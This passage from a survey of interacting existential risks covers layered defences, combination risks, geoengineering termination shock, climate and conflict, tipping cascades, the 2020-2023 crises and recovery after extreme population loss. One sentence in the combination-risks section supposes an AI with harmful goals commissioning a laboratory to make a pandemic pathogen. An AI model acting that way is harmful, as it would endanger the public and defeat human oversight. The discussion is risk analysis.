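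A first shock can also leave the world more vulnerable to a second shock with a separate cause. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) illustrates this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife, where parked aircraft blocked the usual route to the end of the runway. Departing planes therefore had to taxi along the runway itself. The attack had disabled a safeguard at a different airport, but the collision also required a separate mistake, a takeoff without clearance. At Fukushima, by contrast, the tsunami was enough to cause the next failure.

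Finally, a response to one danger can create or worsen another. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia were also dealing with one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. According to ALLFED, lockdowns and limits on the movement of workers combined with the swarms to strain food supplies far more than either would have alone. Similarly, a government that bans food exports when world prices rise may protect its own consumers, but it pushes prices up further for everyone else, which gives other governments a reason to do the same.

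Most real cases mix these routes. A drought and a heat wave have a common cause, but dry soil also heats up faster than wet soil, so the drought makes the heat wave worse.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that few of the many things that harm people could cause extinction because humanity has three layers of defence. The first is prevention, since people usually notice harmful activities and discourage them. The second is response, stopping a disaster from growing into a global catastrophe once it has begun. The third is resilience, the ability to survive a global catastrophe and recover. People live all over the planet, some have several years of stored food, and a few survivors might be able to rebuild.

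Extinction requires all three layers to fail. Its probability for a given risk is therefore:

p = c × g × e

Here, c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. If each is 0.1, the chance of extinction is 0.001, or one in 1,000.

If hostility between great powers raised each number to 0.15, the risk would more than triple, to about 0.0034, even though each layer would be only 50% more likely to fail. If the hostility weakened only one layer, the risk would rise by 50%, and if it weakened two, by 125%. A factor that does modest damage to every layer can therefore matter more than one that does serious damage to a single layer. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count even regional wars that never spread as risk factors. Such wars make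 global cooperation harder, and many defences depend on it.

A factor's effect also depends on the risk. A large asteroid causes global damage at once, so g is already close to 1 and hostility can't raise it much. Hostility doesn't make asteroids more common either, though it might delay a joint mission to deflect one. It would do most of its harm after the impact, by making it harder for survivors to share food. People have more chances to respond to a pandemic, so a factor that delays the response can do more harm. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a spreading disaster is more likely to get past the second layer if it undermines cooperation, goes unrecognised for a long time (as a disease with a long incubation period would), or moves too fast for anyone to react.

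The multiplication works even when the layers' failures are correlated, because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures. But it is easy to use each layer's overall failure rate by mistake, which can understate the risk. Suppose that half of all possible futures have good international institutions, in which each of the three layers has a 5% chance of failing, and half have bad ones, in which each has a 15% chance. Each layer's average failure rate is 10%, which would suggest a risk of 0.1³, or 0.001. The true risk is the average of 0.05³ and 0.15³, or 0.00175. It is higher because if prevention fails, that is evidence that the institutions are bad, and so that the next layer is weaker than average too. Correlation raises the risk here, as it did in the earlier case where only a double disaster was existential.

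The same hazard can defeat the layers of defence in different ways. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare two nuclear wars. One starts with a false alarm and causes a nuclear winter in which everyone starves. The other escalates from a conventional war and leaves survivors who never rebuild and are eventually killed by a disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. Better early-warning systems would help prevent a war started by a false alarm but do little to stop a conventional war from escalating.

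The formula also helps compare defensive measures. Halving any of its three numbers halves the risk, whatever that number's starting value, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest asking which number would be easiest to halve. The cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out, so a large enough budget should usually be split among all three. The formula covers only extinction, so it leaves out permanent dictatorship, which the third layer, as they define it, would not stop.

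### Brennan's combination risks

Ozy Brennan's *Combination existential risks* (2019) uses animal extinction, which often has several causes, to show that threats can together endanger a species that could have survived each of them alone. The black-footed ferret, for example, is endangered because it lost its habitat and because hunting and plague reduced its prey, the prairie dog. Brennan acknowledges that habitat loss and hunting are not serious existential risks for humans. EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* adds that the events that make up a compound risk may or may not be existential risks in their own right.

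Brennan distinguishes three types of combination. In one, several forces reduce the human population in turn. For example, a nuclear war might leave survivors only in New Zealand, which has about five million people, and a pandemic might then strike them. A disease that killed 99.9% of them would leave about 5,000 people, who might be too few or too scattered to sustain themselves. The same disease would leave about eight million people if it struck today's world, so the war would make humanity more vulnerable to extinction even though the disease is no deadlier.

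In another type, one event causes a second that would not otherwise have happened. Climate change might raise international tension and lead to a war, or to a race to build advanced AI. The first event makes the second more likely, but no more destructive than if it had come about some other way.

Brennan's remaining type covers catastrophes that need two events, neither of which is enough alone. The example is an AI with harmful goals that commissions a laboratory to make a pandemic pathogen. This category is the least useful of the three, because almost every catastrophe has more than one necessary condition. A nuclear war needs both a crisis and nuclear weapons, but most people would call it one risk. The category does at least show where someone could intervene. In the AI example, laboratories could block the plan by screening their orders, even if nobody had solved the problem of harmful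 AI.

### The double catastrophe

*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) is the most detailed study of a single combination of risks. It concerns stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering in which aircraft or other devices spread fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the Earth. This would be cheap compared with cutting emissions, perhaps as little as several billion dollars a year, and could be ready within about a decade. But the particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them.

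If the injections stopped while greenhouse gases remained high, the warming they had masked would return quickly. Simulations cited by Baum and colleagues show temperatures rising by about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate when the paper was written, until they reach the level they would have had without geoengineering. The longer emissions had continued during the injections, the worse the rebound would be.

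Any government able to continue the injections would have a strong reason to do so. Baum and colleagues therefore consider what could leave governments unable to continue, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war severe enough to cause a general collapse. How large the collapse must be depends on who runs the programme. If a single country ran it, a local disaster might stop it, but other countries could restart the injections and then phase them out slowly. If a broad coalition ran it, the collapse would have to be enormous. The Second World War would not have been large enough, nor would the First World War and the 1918 flu combined, because the United States and other countries came through both periods with their industry intact.

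Suppose a pandemic has killed most people and ended long-distance trade. The survivors live mainly in farming regions. Their fertiliser and fuel run out, and yields fall as they go back to manual labour. These communities might well manage, since people lived without machines for most of history. But if the climate then starts to change within a few growing seasons, farmers will no longer know which crops will suit next year's weather, and the scientists who could have told them are gone. Even if they guess correctly, they may not have the right seeds. Baum and colleagues think people might adapt and rebuild, but could not rule out extinction.

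Whether geoengineering would raise or lower existential risk then depends on a comparison. Baum and colleagues assume that successful geoengineering carries almost no risk of permanently destroying advanced civilisation, and that it would hardly ever stop without a collapse. Under those assumptions, their calculation simplifies to:

reduction in risk ≈ (1 − q) × r − q × x

Here q is the chance of a collapse large enough to stop the injections, r is the chance that ordinary climate change would permanently destroy civilisation if there were no such collapse, and x is the amount by which the sudden return of warming raises the chance that a collapse becomes permanent. If r were 0.1% and x were 5%, both invented figures, geoengineering would lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points when q is 1% and raise it by about the same amount when q is 3%. It would break even when q is just under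 2%. Whether geoengineering reduces the risk therefore depends on the chance of pandemics and nuclear wars, which a study of the climate alone would leave out.

If climate change is very unlikely to destroy civilisation by itself, minimising existential risk may mean refusing a technology that would very probably spare people a great deal of suffering. Baum and colleagues accept that strictly maximising expected value leads to this result, but they doubt that people suffering from severe warming would abide by it. They even consider whether scientists should avoid developing the technology so that later governments are not tempted to use it.

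The double catastrophe can be decisive only if the first collapse is severe enough to stop particle injection but mild enough that humanity would have recovered in a stable climate. The collapse must end the ability to inject particles everywhere, including in any surviving country with suitable aircraft, for long enough that the existing particles disappear. Nobody knows how wide this range of severity is. Baum and colleagues recommend spreading the capacity for injection across many countries, which would narrow the range, and using less aerosol in the first place. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* notes that researchers still disagree about how serious and manageable a sudden stop would be. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, use the same technology as a case study of why climate interventions need rigorous analysis of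 their possible harms.

### Hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk

Researchers who study the world as a single complex system divide the sources of global catastrophic risk into four parts. They argue that the usual lists of existential risks, which name hazards such as asteroids, pathogens and nuclear weapons, leave out much of the explanation.

A hazard is an event or process that could directly cause harm. A society's vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. Amplification is the growth of harm far beyond the initial impact. In March 2021, the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, costing billions of dollars in lost trade. The grounding was the hazard, the vulnerability was the dependence of so much shipping on one narrow channel, and the amplification was the spread of delays from one port and factory to the next.

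Latent risk is danger that present actions create but that becomes active only under certain future conditions. One example is the rebound from interrupted geoengineering, a danger that grows while the programme is working and appears only when it stops. Another is using up the most accessible fossil fuels, which makes little difference to the chance of a collapse but would leave survivors trying to industrialise again without the cheap energy that made it possible the first time.

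These researchers also stress that many of the hazards come from within the system. Nobody chooses an asteroid impact, but governments build nuclear weapons because their rivals have them, and companies sell fossil fuels because it pays. The same incentives create vulnerability. A firm that keeps no spare stock saves money every year until its supplier fails, and most of the cost of the failure may then fall on other people. Each decision can be sensible for the person who makes it and still leave everyone more exposed. (Whether such changes can slowly wear resilience down until a modest shock becomes irreversible is a separate question.)

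*What could go wrong?*, a newsletter post, describes an attempt to find the hazards most likely to escalate in this way. Through a literature review, expert consultations and a survey covering 302 hazards, the researchers picked out ten that could set off cascades leading to a global or existential catastrophe if combined with certain vulnerabilities. The ten include nuclear weapons and deadly pandemics, but also less obvious hazards such as harmful algal blooms and disruption to infrastructure. An algal bloom could lead to such a catastrophe only through its knock-on effects in societies that are already exposed.

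This framework explains where danger comes from better than the three layers of defence do, but it is less useful for measuring that danger. It has no equivalent of the formula for p, and vulnerability is hard to separate from amplification, since a society is vulnerable partly because it amplifies shocks. The two approaches fit together fairly well, because reducing hazards is prevention and limiting amplification is mostly response. Latent risk is easy to miss because it mainly threatens resilience, which is not tested until prevention and response have failed.

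### Interactions that reduce risk

Some dangers partly offset each other. A nuclear winter during intense global warming would leave average temperatures less extreme than either would alone. The offset would be temporary, because smoke clears within years while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. In the double catastrophe, Baum and colleagues expect that a nuclear war would first cool the Earth sharply. Survivors would then face a second abrupt change of climate, with temperatures climbing steeply as the smoke and the aerosol particles disappeared together.

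A measure against one danger may have both good and bad effects on others. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that they might also happen to hinder terrorists. Nuclear power reduces greenhouse gas emissions but may help nuclear weapons spread. Trade makes local food shortages less dangerous because a region with a bad harvest can buy from its neighbours, but when many regions rely on the same few exporters, one large failure can hurt them all. Even coordination between countries, which most writers on existential risk favour, can increase this kind of dependence if governments manage it badly.

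The net effect of an action depends on the size of the risks it changes. For example, a hypothetical programme to collect and study dangerous viruses might halve the existential risk from natural pandemics but raise the risk from engineered ones by a relative 1%, because some of its findings would leak. Ord estimates these risks at one in 10,000 for natural pandemics and one in 30 for engineered ones, so the programme would remove about 0.005 percentage points of risk and add about 0.033. The harm would be more than six times the benefit, even though the benefit looks far larger as a relative change.

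The effect of rivalry between great powers is harder to judge, because it speeds up work on both weapons, which can raise a risk, and defences, which can lower it. Clare pointed out that defences built against an attack might also protect against accidents. In terms of the three layers, suppose that rivalry makes a catastrophic use of some new weapon 50% more likely, but that better defences cut by a third the chance that the catastrophe becomes global. The two effects then cancel (1.5 × ⅔ = 1). If the defences cut that chance by half, rivalry reduces the total risk by a quarter. If they cut it by only a tenth, rivalry raises the total risk by 35%. Nobody can estimate either effect precisely enough to choose between these cases. A working missile shield can also give a country's rivals a reason to build more missiles, because the country has less to fear from retaliation.

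The other possible benefit Clare saw in a divided world was variety of policy. COVID-19 could have done more damage if every country had copied one of the less successful policies. But whether variety helps depends on how many countries must fail to cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of adopting a disastrous policy. If they all copy one another, there is a 10% chance that all ten get it wrong and a 90% chance that none does. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten get it wrong falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does rises to 65%.

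Differences between countries' policies are valuable when a single well-governed country could preserve civilisation, for instance by keeping a disease out and later helping others to rebuild, but dangerous when one careless country could cause the disaster, as when an engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory. Both could be true of the same pandemic. Common rules on laboratory safety would make an escape less likely, and different policies on borders and quarantine would make it more likely that some country stayed free of the disease.

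## How strong is the evidence that global risks interact?

No existential catastrophe has happened, so the evidence about interactions comes from smaller disasters, models and expert judgement. To show that climate change raises existential risk by making war more likely, for example, one needs evidence that climate affects war and that the additional wars would raise the chance of permanent harm. Researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence on questions of the first kind, but very little on the second.

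### Climate and armed conflict

The effect of climate on armed conflict is one of the most closely studied and most disputed links between two global risks. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published "Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa", by the economist Marshall Burke and colleagues, in 2009 and "Climate not to blame for African civil wars", by the political scientist Halvard Buhaug, in 2010.

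Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, pooled the results of earlier research. They measured climate in standard deviations, which express how unusual a year is for a given place. Roughly one year in six is at least one standard deviation hotter than average. Their median estimates were that violence between individuals becomes 4% more frequent, and conflict between groups 14% more frequent, with each standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall.

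The underlying research mostly compares a population with itself at different times. Comparing hot countries with cool ones would be less reliable, because they also differ in wealth, history and government, any of which might explain why the hot countries have more wars. Whether a particular country has a hot year is close to random, so comparing its hot years with its cooler ones comes fairly close to an intervention in Pearl's sense.

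The 14% is a relative change. If a country had a 2% chance of a civil war starting in an ordinary year, its chance in a hot year would be about 2.3%. Hsiang and colleagues expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. Compounding the 14% for each standard deviation would give 30% to 69% more conflict between groups, but this extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The true effect could be smaller, because a hotter climate gives farmers time to change crops or move, whereas a single hot year takes them by surprise. It could also be larger, because a hotter climate could do damage that no single year does, such as drying out a region for good.

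In 2014 Buhaug and many colleagues objected to how Hsiang and Burke had chosen and combined studies of climate and conflict. They judged the research overall to be mixed and inconclusive. *Quantifying the influence of climate on human conflict* draws on 60 studies from fields as different as archaeology, criminology and psychology. An average is easiest to interpret when the studies measure versions of the same effect, and it isn't obvious that bar fights and civil wars are similar enough. A pooled estimate would also be too high if researchers tried several measures of rainfall and published only the one that gave a clear result.

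For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues considered about 65 researchers for an expert panel, invited 12 with a wide range of views and disciplines, and recruited 11. Each expert gave probabilities in a six-to-eight-hour interview. The group then met for two days, and the experts could revise their answers afterward. Burke and Buhaug both took part. Panel members writing on New Security Beat counted them among the most vociferous of the earlier opponents.

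The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the previous century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced ran from 3% to 20%, and every expert's range included 10%. Of 16 possible causes, they ranked four as particularly influential: low economic development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They ranked climate low for influence but first for uncertainty.

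These figures don't measure climate's contribution in the sense of Ord's button, because a risk that climate has "influenced" might not disappear without that influence. The influence may have been slight, and some of it may have made conflict less likely. The geographer Mike Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, also criticises Mach and colleagues for ambiguity between climate and climate change. Their estimate covers droughts, floods and El Niño, which would have happened in some form without human emissions, so only part of the 3% to 20% can be due to global warming.

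On average, the experts in Mach and colleagues' study thought that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of past conflicts. When asked separately about the future, they put the average probability of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% with about 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and at 26% with about 4 °C. The three figures don't form a single series, because the first is a share of past conflicts and the other two are probabilities of a general change. At 4 °C, individual answers ranged from 10% to 50%. The experts also had to assume that societies would be as rich and as well governed as today's, although by then they may be richer, poorer or organised quite differently.

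The experts had little confidence in any account of how climate leads to conflict. Economic shocks are a plausible route. When drought ruins a harvest, a young man gives up less income by joining a militia. Yet scarcity can also encourage neighbours to agree on how to share water, or leave people too busy finding food to fight. The experts considered the causes of conflict that climate affects most, such as economic shocks, less influential overall. The four most influential causes depend mainly on factors other than climate.

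The main limitation for existential risk is that Mach and colleagues looked only at organised conflict within countries. Most of the research they drew on covers the period since 1945, when many such wars took place in weak states that had emerged from colonial empires. Great powers have strong governments and, for the most part, developed economies. The evidence is therefore best for the wars that seem least likely to lead to an existential catastrophe, although a civil war can draw in outside powers. Researchers have also paid more attention to places where fighting followed climate shocks than to places that stayed peaceful.

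### Tipping elements

A tipping element is a large part of the climate system that can shift into a different state, perhaps irreversibly, once warming passes a threshold. *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming* (Wunderling, Donges and colleagues, 2021) models four of them: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest, and the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards.

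The model describes each element by one number, x, which is about −1 in the present state and about +1 once the element has tipped. It changes over time according to:

dx/dt = (−x³ + x + c + k) / τ

Here c stands for the push from global warming, k for the push from the other elements, and τ for how slowly the element responds. Without k, the element stays near −1 until c reaches about 0.38. At that point its present state stops being stable, and x moves to the upper state by itself. The push on element i from its neighbours is:

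k = ½ × the sum of dᵢⱼ(xⱼ + 1) over the other elements j

A neighbour in its original state has xⱼ = −1 and contributes nothing. Once it has tipped, xⱼ is +1 and it contributes dᵢⱼ, which is positive if the link is destabilising and negative if it is stabilising. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, so that link is positive. A weaker circulation brings less heat to Greenland, which protects its ice, so the reverse link is negative.

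The thresholds and the strength of the links are very uncertain, so Wunderling and colleagues ran about 3.7 million simulations with different values drawn from the plausible ranges. The table gives the share of simulations in which elements had tipped by 2 °C of warming. An interaction strength of 1 means the links matter as much as an element's own dynamics.

| Highest interaction strength allowed | Nothing tips | One element tips | Two or more tip in a cascade |
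|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 56% | 5% |

At least one element tips in 61% of the simulations, however strong the links are. This largely follows from the way the model works. An element has almost no effect on the others until it tips, so interactions can do little to cause the first tipping, but they do change how many elements tip afterwards.

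With the strongest links, the average threshold fell by about 2.75 °C for the Atlantic circulation and by about 1.2 °C for West Antarctica. Greenland's threshold tended to rise because of the protective link. The ice sheets started most cascades, mainly because they have the lowest thresholds, and the Atlantic circulation often passed these cascades on.

The percentages are shares of simulations, not probabilities. Wunderling and colleagues call the model a "hypotheses generator". They gave every value within a range the same weight. They took the strengths of the links from an expert survey published in 2009, so the results show what those experts' judgements imply but don't test them. Some individual links have independent support. For example, climate records suggest that the Atlantic circulation slowed during cold spells at the end of the last ice age.

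The simulations also run until the system settles, and tipping can take anywhere from a few years to thousands of years. A cascade that raised sea levels over a thousand years would be a very different problem from one that ruined harvests within a decade. The model doesn't represent people, so it can't show whether either cascade would destroy civilisation.

### Planetary boundaries

Planetary boundaries are proposed limits on human disturbance of the Earth, including climate change, species loss, freshwater use and fertiliser runoff into rivers and seas. Their proponents call the range within all the limits a safe operating space. In 2020, researchers surveyed how these processes affect one another and made provisional estimates of the strength of the links. They found a dense network in which most interactions amplify human impacts. For instance, clearing forest releases carbon, and the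 resulting warming dries out more forest.

The effect of links between risks depends heavily on their strength. If two processes, A and B, are linked so that each unit of damage to one causes 0.2 units of damage to the other, one unit of direct damage to A grows to 1 / (1 − 0.2²), or about 1.04 units, once the effects have gone back and forth. If the links were 0.7, the same unit would grow to almost two. At a strength of 1, the damage would grow without limit. Knowing that most links are positive is therefore not enough to tell whether they would add slightly to the damage or make it grow without limit.

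If interactions amplify damage, people can do less direct damage before crossing a boundary, so the safe operating space is smaller than if the boundaries were independent. This is a good reason to manage the boundaries together, but much weaker evidence about existential risk. The boundaries mark a departure from the environmental conditions in which modern societies developed. A world outside several of them would be more dangerous and probably poorer, but they do not show the point at which civilisation could not recover.

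### The shocks of 2020 to 2023

Within about two years, the world went through a pandemic, the largest European war since 1945, and steep rises in food and energy prices. Many writers began to call this a "polycrisis", meaning several global crises so entangled that together they do more harm than they would separately. The definition requires the crises to be causally connected, not just simultaneous.

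Coincidence alone would produce clusters of global crises fairly often. Suppose there are five kinds of global shock, each with an independent 10% chance of starting in any year. The chance that a given kind starts within a three-year period is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance that at least two of the five start within that period is about 41%. Most writing on the subject lists more than five kinds of shock, which makes the chance higher. So a cluster of crises is weak evidence of interaction until someone has traced the links between them.

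Several links in this period are easy to trace. In 2020 lockdowns cut demand for oil so sharply that producers reduced their output, and when demand came back in 2021, supply didn't keep up. Natural gas is the main raw material for nitrogen fertiliser, so when gas became expensive, fertiliser did too, and some European factories cut production. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and the fighting closed the Black Sea ports that had handled most of Ukraine's grain exports. The two countries had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports. Indonesia then restricted exports of palm oil and India restricted exports of wheat, which made these foods scarcer elsewhere.

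The evidence in these cases is about as strong as it gets for a single historical episode. In each case, the mechanism is identifiable and the effect followed the cause within months. The effect also appeared where we would expect it from the mechanism, in fertiliser plants that use gas and in countries that had bought Ukrainian wheat.

The link from the pandemic to the war is far weaker. Some commentators have speculated that isolation during the pandemic hardened Vladimir Putin's views, but nobody has shown that he would not have invaded Ukraine otherwise. The drought in the Horn of Africa, where rainy seasons failed repeatedly from late 2020, was unrelated to either the pandemic or the war. It was still part of the same disaster for people there, who had lost their own harvests just as imported food became expensive.

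People also blame the war for price rises that came before it. World food prices rose by about three-quarters between May 2020 and March 2022, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's index, and more than half of that rise came before the invasion. A little of the earlier rise may also be due to the conflict, because Russia had restricted its gas supplies to Europe in 2021. Attributing the whole rise to the war would more than double its estimated effect.

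By the autumn of 2022 the food index had fallen below its level at the time of the invasion, and it fell further in 2023 while the war continued. A deal brokered by the United Nations and Turkey had reopened Ukrainian ports for a time, and farmers and traders elsewhere had responded to the high prices by selling more. Trade therefore helped absorb the shock as well as spread it. In 2023 UN agencies estimated that about 120 million more people had gone hungry in 2022 than in 2019. That increase is terrible, but recovery from it is possible. The episode is strong evidence that shocks spread between health, energy and food. It doesn't show how far larger shocks would spread, because a system may absorb moderate shocks well and fail suddenly under a severe one.

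### RAND's assessment

In 2022 the United States Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, carried it out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). They covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, artificial intelligence, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. They concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the coming decade, mainly because of human activities.

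Willis and colleagues name four factors behind the changes in risk: technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that threaten social stability, and "interactions among the hazards themselves". The first three would count as risk or security factors in Ord's sense. The assessment lists interactions and was written for the American government, which shows that the idea is no longer confined to specialists in existential risk. But including them is still an expert judgement based on much the same evidence that everyone else has.

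Artificial intelligence is the clearest example in their summary table, where they describe its interactions more broadly than those of any other hazard. They say that it amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. But AI is also among the hazards for which they have the least data, and in the same table they report little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling of AI risk.

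Willis and colleagues at RAND put the chance of warming beyond 4 °C at less than 1%. The most alarming estimate from Mach and colleagues, a 26% probability of a substantial increase in conflict, therefore applies to a level of warming that the RAND team considers very unlikely. The 13% estimate for 2 °C may matter more, since Willis and colleagues call that much warming likely.

Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%, which makes interactions with other risks very hard to measure. If climate change raised the chance of nuclear war by a tenth, the increase would be about 8 percentage points at the top of that range and almost nothing at the bottom. No historical record could show which figure was right.

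### Recovery after the world wars

The first half of the twentieth century offers some evidence that interactions between disasters don't easily get out of control. The First World War overlapped with the 1918 flu, and the Second World War followed a worldwide depression. Although the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, that population grew from about 2.3 billion in 1940 to about 2.5 billion in 1950. Hiroshima lost a large part of its population to the atomic bomb but passed its pre-war population within about fifteen years.

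This is good evidence that people can rebuild quickly after losing a few per cent of the world's population, or even after the destruction of a whole city. But American industry was undamaged, those rebuilding could get food and machinery from abroad, and most governments still worked or soon did again. A catastrophe that hit every industrial region at once would remove all these advantages.

Selection also skews the historical record. If an earlier catastrophe had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to study it, so we would find a record of survival however likely extinction had been. This limits what the record can show about extinction. It can still include collapses that people lived through, and many societies have collapsed without recovering while humanity as a whole carried on.

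Population is a poor measure of existential risk. The world had more people in 1950 than before the Second World War, but it also had nuclear weapons. The United States had begun its atomic bomb programme largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The war therefore hastened the development of a technology that could threaten civilisation, as Ord says wars between great powers do. Physicists had discovered fission before the war, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually. The war affected when that happened and in what political conditions, and it is difficult to say how much safer a slower start would have been. Still, this is one of the few well-documented cases in which a risk factor contributed to an existential risk, and it happened while the population was recovering.

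### Rodriguez on extreme losses of population

Rodriguez, whose estimate for nuclear winter Clare had used, asked whether the survivors of a catastrophe with losses far greater than any in history would die out within about a generation. Rodriguez assumed that the catastrophe had caused civilisation to collapse, meaning that nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government had stopped working for more than six months.

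| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | infrastructure and severe climate change | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | fairly unlikely |

The survivors would at first live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls this a grace period, which would give them time to learn to farm and fish. The record of stranded explorers is some evidence against this optimism. Members of the Franklin expedition, for example, starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit were able to live. But the explorers didn't know the places they were in, whereas one or two billion people today are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez thinks more than 50 million of these farmers would probably have the skills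 and supplies to carry on.

The other main argument is that extinction requires almost every group of survivors to fail, since repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people. If 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, but Rodriguez doesn't find it plausible that a group so large would have a 99% chance of dying out.

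Interactions matter here because they can make the groups die out together. Suppose that in half of all possible futures the climate is so bad that every group is certain to die out, while in the other half each group has a 98% chance of dying out. Each group's average chance is still 99%, but the chance of human extinction is now at least 50%, instead of the one in 3,000 calculated for independent groups. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make the calculation too optimistic, but finds correlation this strong hard to imagine, since a nuclear winter or a disease would affect some regions much less than others. That seems right for most disasters, but less so for one that somebody designed to reach everyone.

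The same figures suggest that several extreme disasters would have to compound to cause extinction through loss of numbers alone. A disaster that killed 99% of today's population, followed by another that killed 99% of the survivors, would leave about 800,000 people. Rodriguez still considers extinction fairly unlikely at that level, and thinks it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Reaching that point would take a third disaster as deadly as the first two. Brennan's survivors in New Zealand are an exception, because they were no longer spread out.

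All this is informed judgement. Rodriguez reports five to ten hours of research for the section on how people would feed themselves in the first years after a collapse, based on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. Most of the experts Rodriguez spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that the death of half the population would by itself shut down critical systems everywhere, but a few disagreed, and some academics expect civilisation to collapse after smaller losses. The analysis also leaves out a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation and permanent dictatorship. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that one disaster would lead directly to extinction, but much less evidence about compound risks or the other ways to lose humanity's potential.

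### From severe harm to existential harm

The evidence is strongest for links in which one shock makes another kind of harm worse over months or years. Examples include the spread of the 2020 to 2023 shocks through gas, fertiliser and grain, and the role of war in the development of nuclear weapons. Climate probably also affects civil conflict, although the size of the effect is uncertain and other causes matter more. Some of the individual links between tipping elements have a sound physical basis, but estimates of how often cascades would happen depend on models and the judgements fed into them. The claims about AI are based mostly on judgement.

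None of these findings measures a change in the chance of an existential catastrophe, so estimating one requires further assumptions. Suppose the 14% from Hsiang and colleagues applied to wars between great powers, which nobody has shown. If the existential risk from such wars rose in proportion, Ord's guess that they contribute about 1.7 percentage points to total existential risk would rise by about 0.24 points. More research on weather and civil war would improve the 14% figure, which comes from dozens of studies of a different kind of conflict, but it would not make Ord's guess any more reliable.

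The lack of direct evidence doesn't make the last step improbable. There was no direct evidence about nuclear war before 1945 either. But the death toll of a severe past disaster can't by itself show how likely that step is. It would be more useful to know what limited the damage, including whether grain still moved between countries, whether governments kept control of their weapons, and how close the survivors came to losing the means of recovery. Historians and engineers can study these things in disasters that were far from existential.

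## Can slow, limited harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Most accounts of existential catastrophe begin with one enormous shock, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Some researchers argue that a long series of smaller harms could lead to the same result. This accumulation argument has four premises:

1. Many limited harms persist, so new ones arrive before people have repaired the old ones.
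2. These harms weaken systems that everyone depends on, such as food supply and government.
3. Once a system is weak enough, it fails under a shock that it would previously have absorbed.
4. Some of these failures are impossible to reverse.

Each of the four premises is easy to illustrate on its own. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, corruption weakens governments, badly run banks fail in ordinary recessions, and extinct species don't come back. It is much harder to show that all four premises hold in a single chain of events.

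If a gradual process destroyed humanity's potential, the loss would be just as great as if it had happened in a day. Ord's definition of catastrophe might seem to exclude such a process, because a passage quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". But this is mostly a point about wording, since Ord could still call the final failure the decisive event, even if decades of earlier damage had made it possible.

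### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, take a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Exposure is the way a hazard and a vulnerability come into contact. Badly built houses are vulnerable to earthquakes, but they are exposed only if they stand in an earthquake zone.

Liu and colleagues accept that a few hazards would be enough by themselves to cause an existential catastrophe, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. They object that researchers have concentrated on such hazards and neglected slower routes to the same outcome. They call the slower routes "boring apocalypses", partly because many historians describe the fall of civilisations as a long decline with many interacting causes.

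One way to sort vulnerabilities is by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others come from inaction, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes. People create others by accident. For example, growing the same few staple crops everywhere leaves the food supply open to a single disease, and a design flaw in a widely used computer chip affects machines all over the world.

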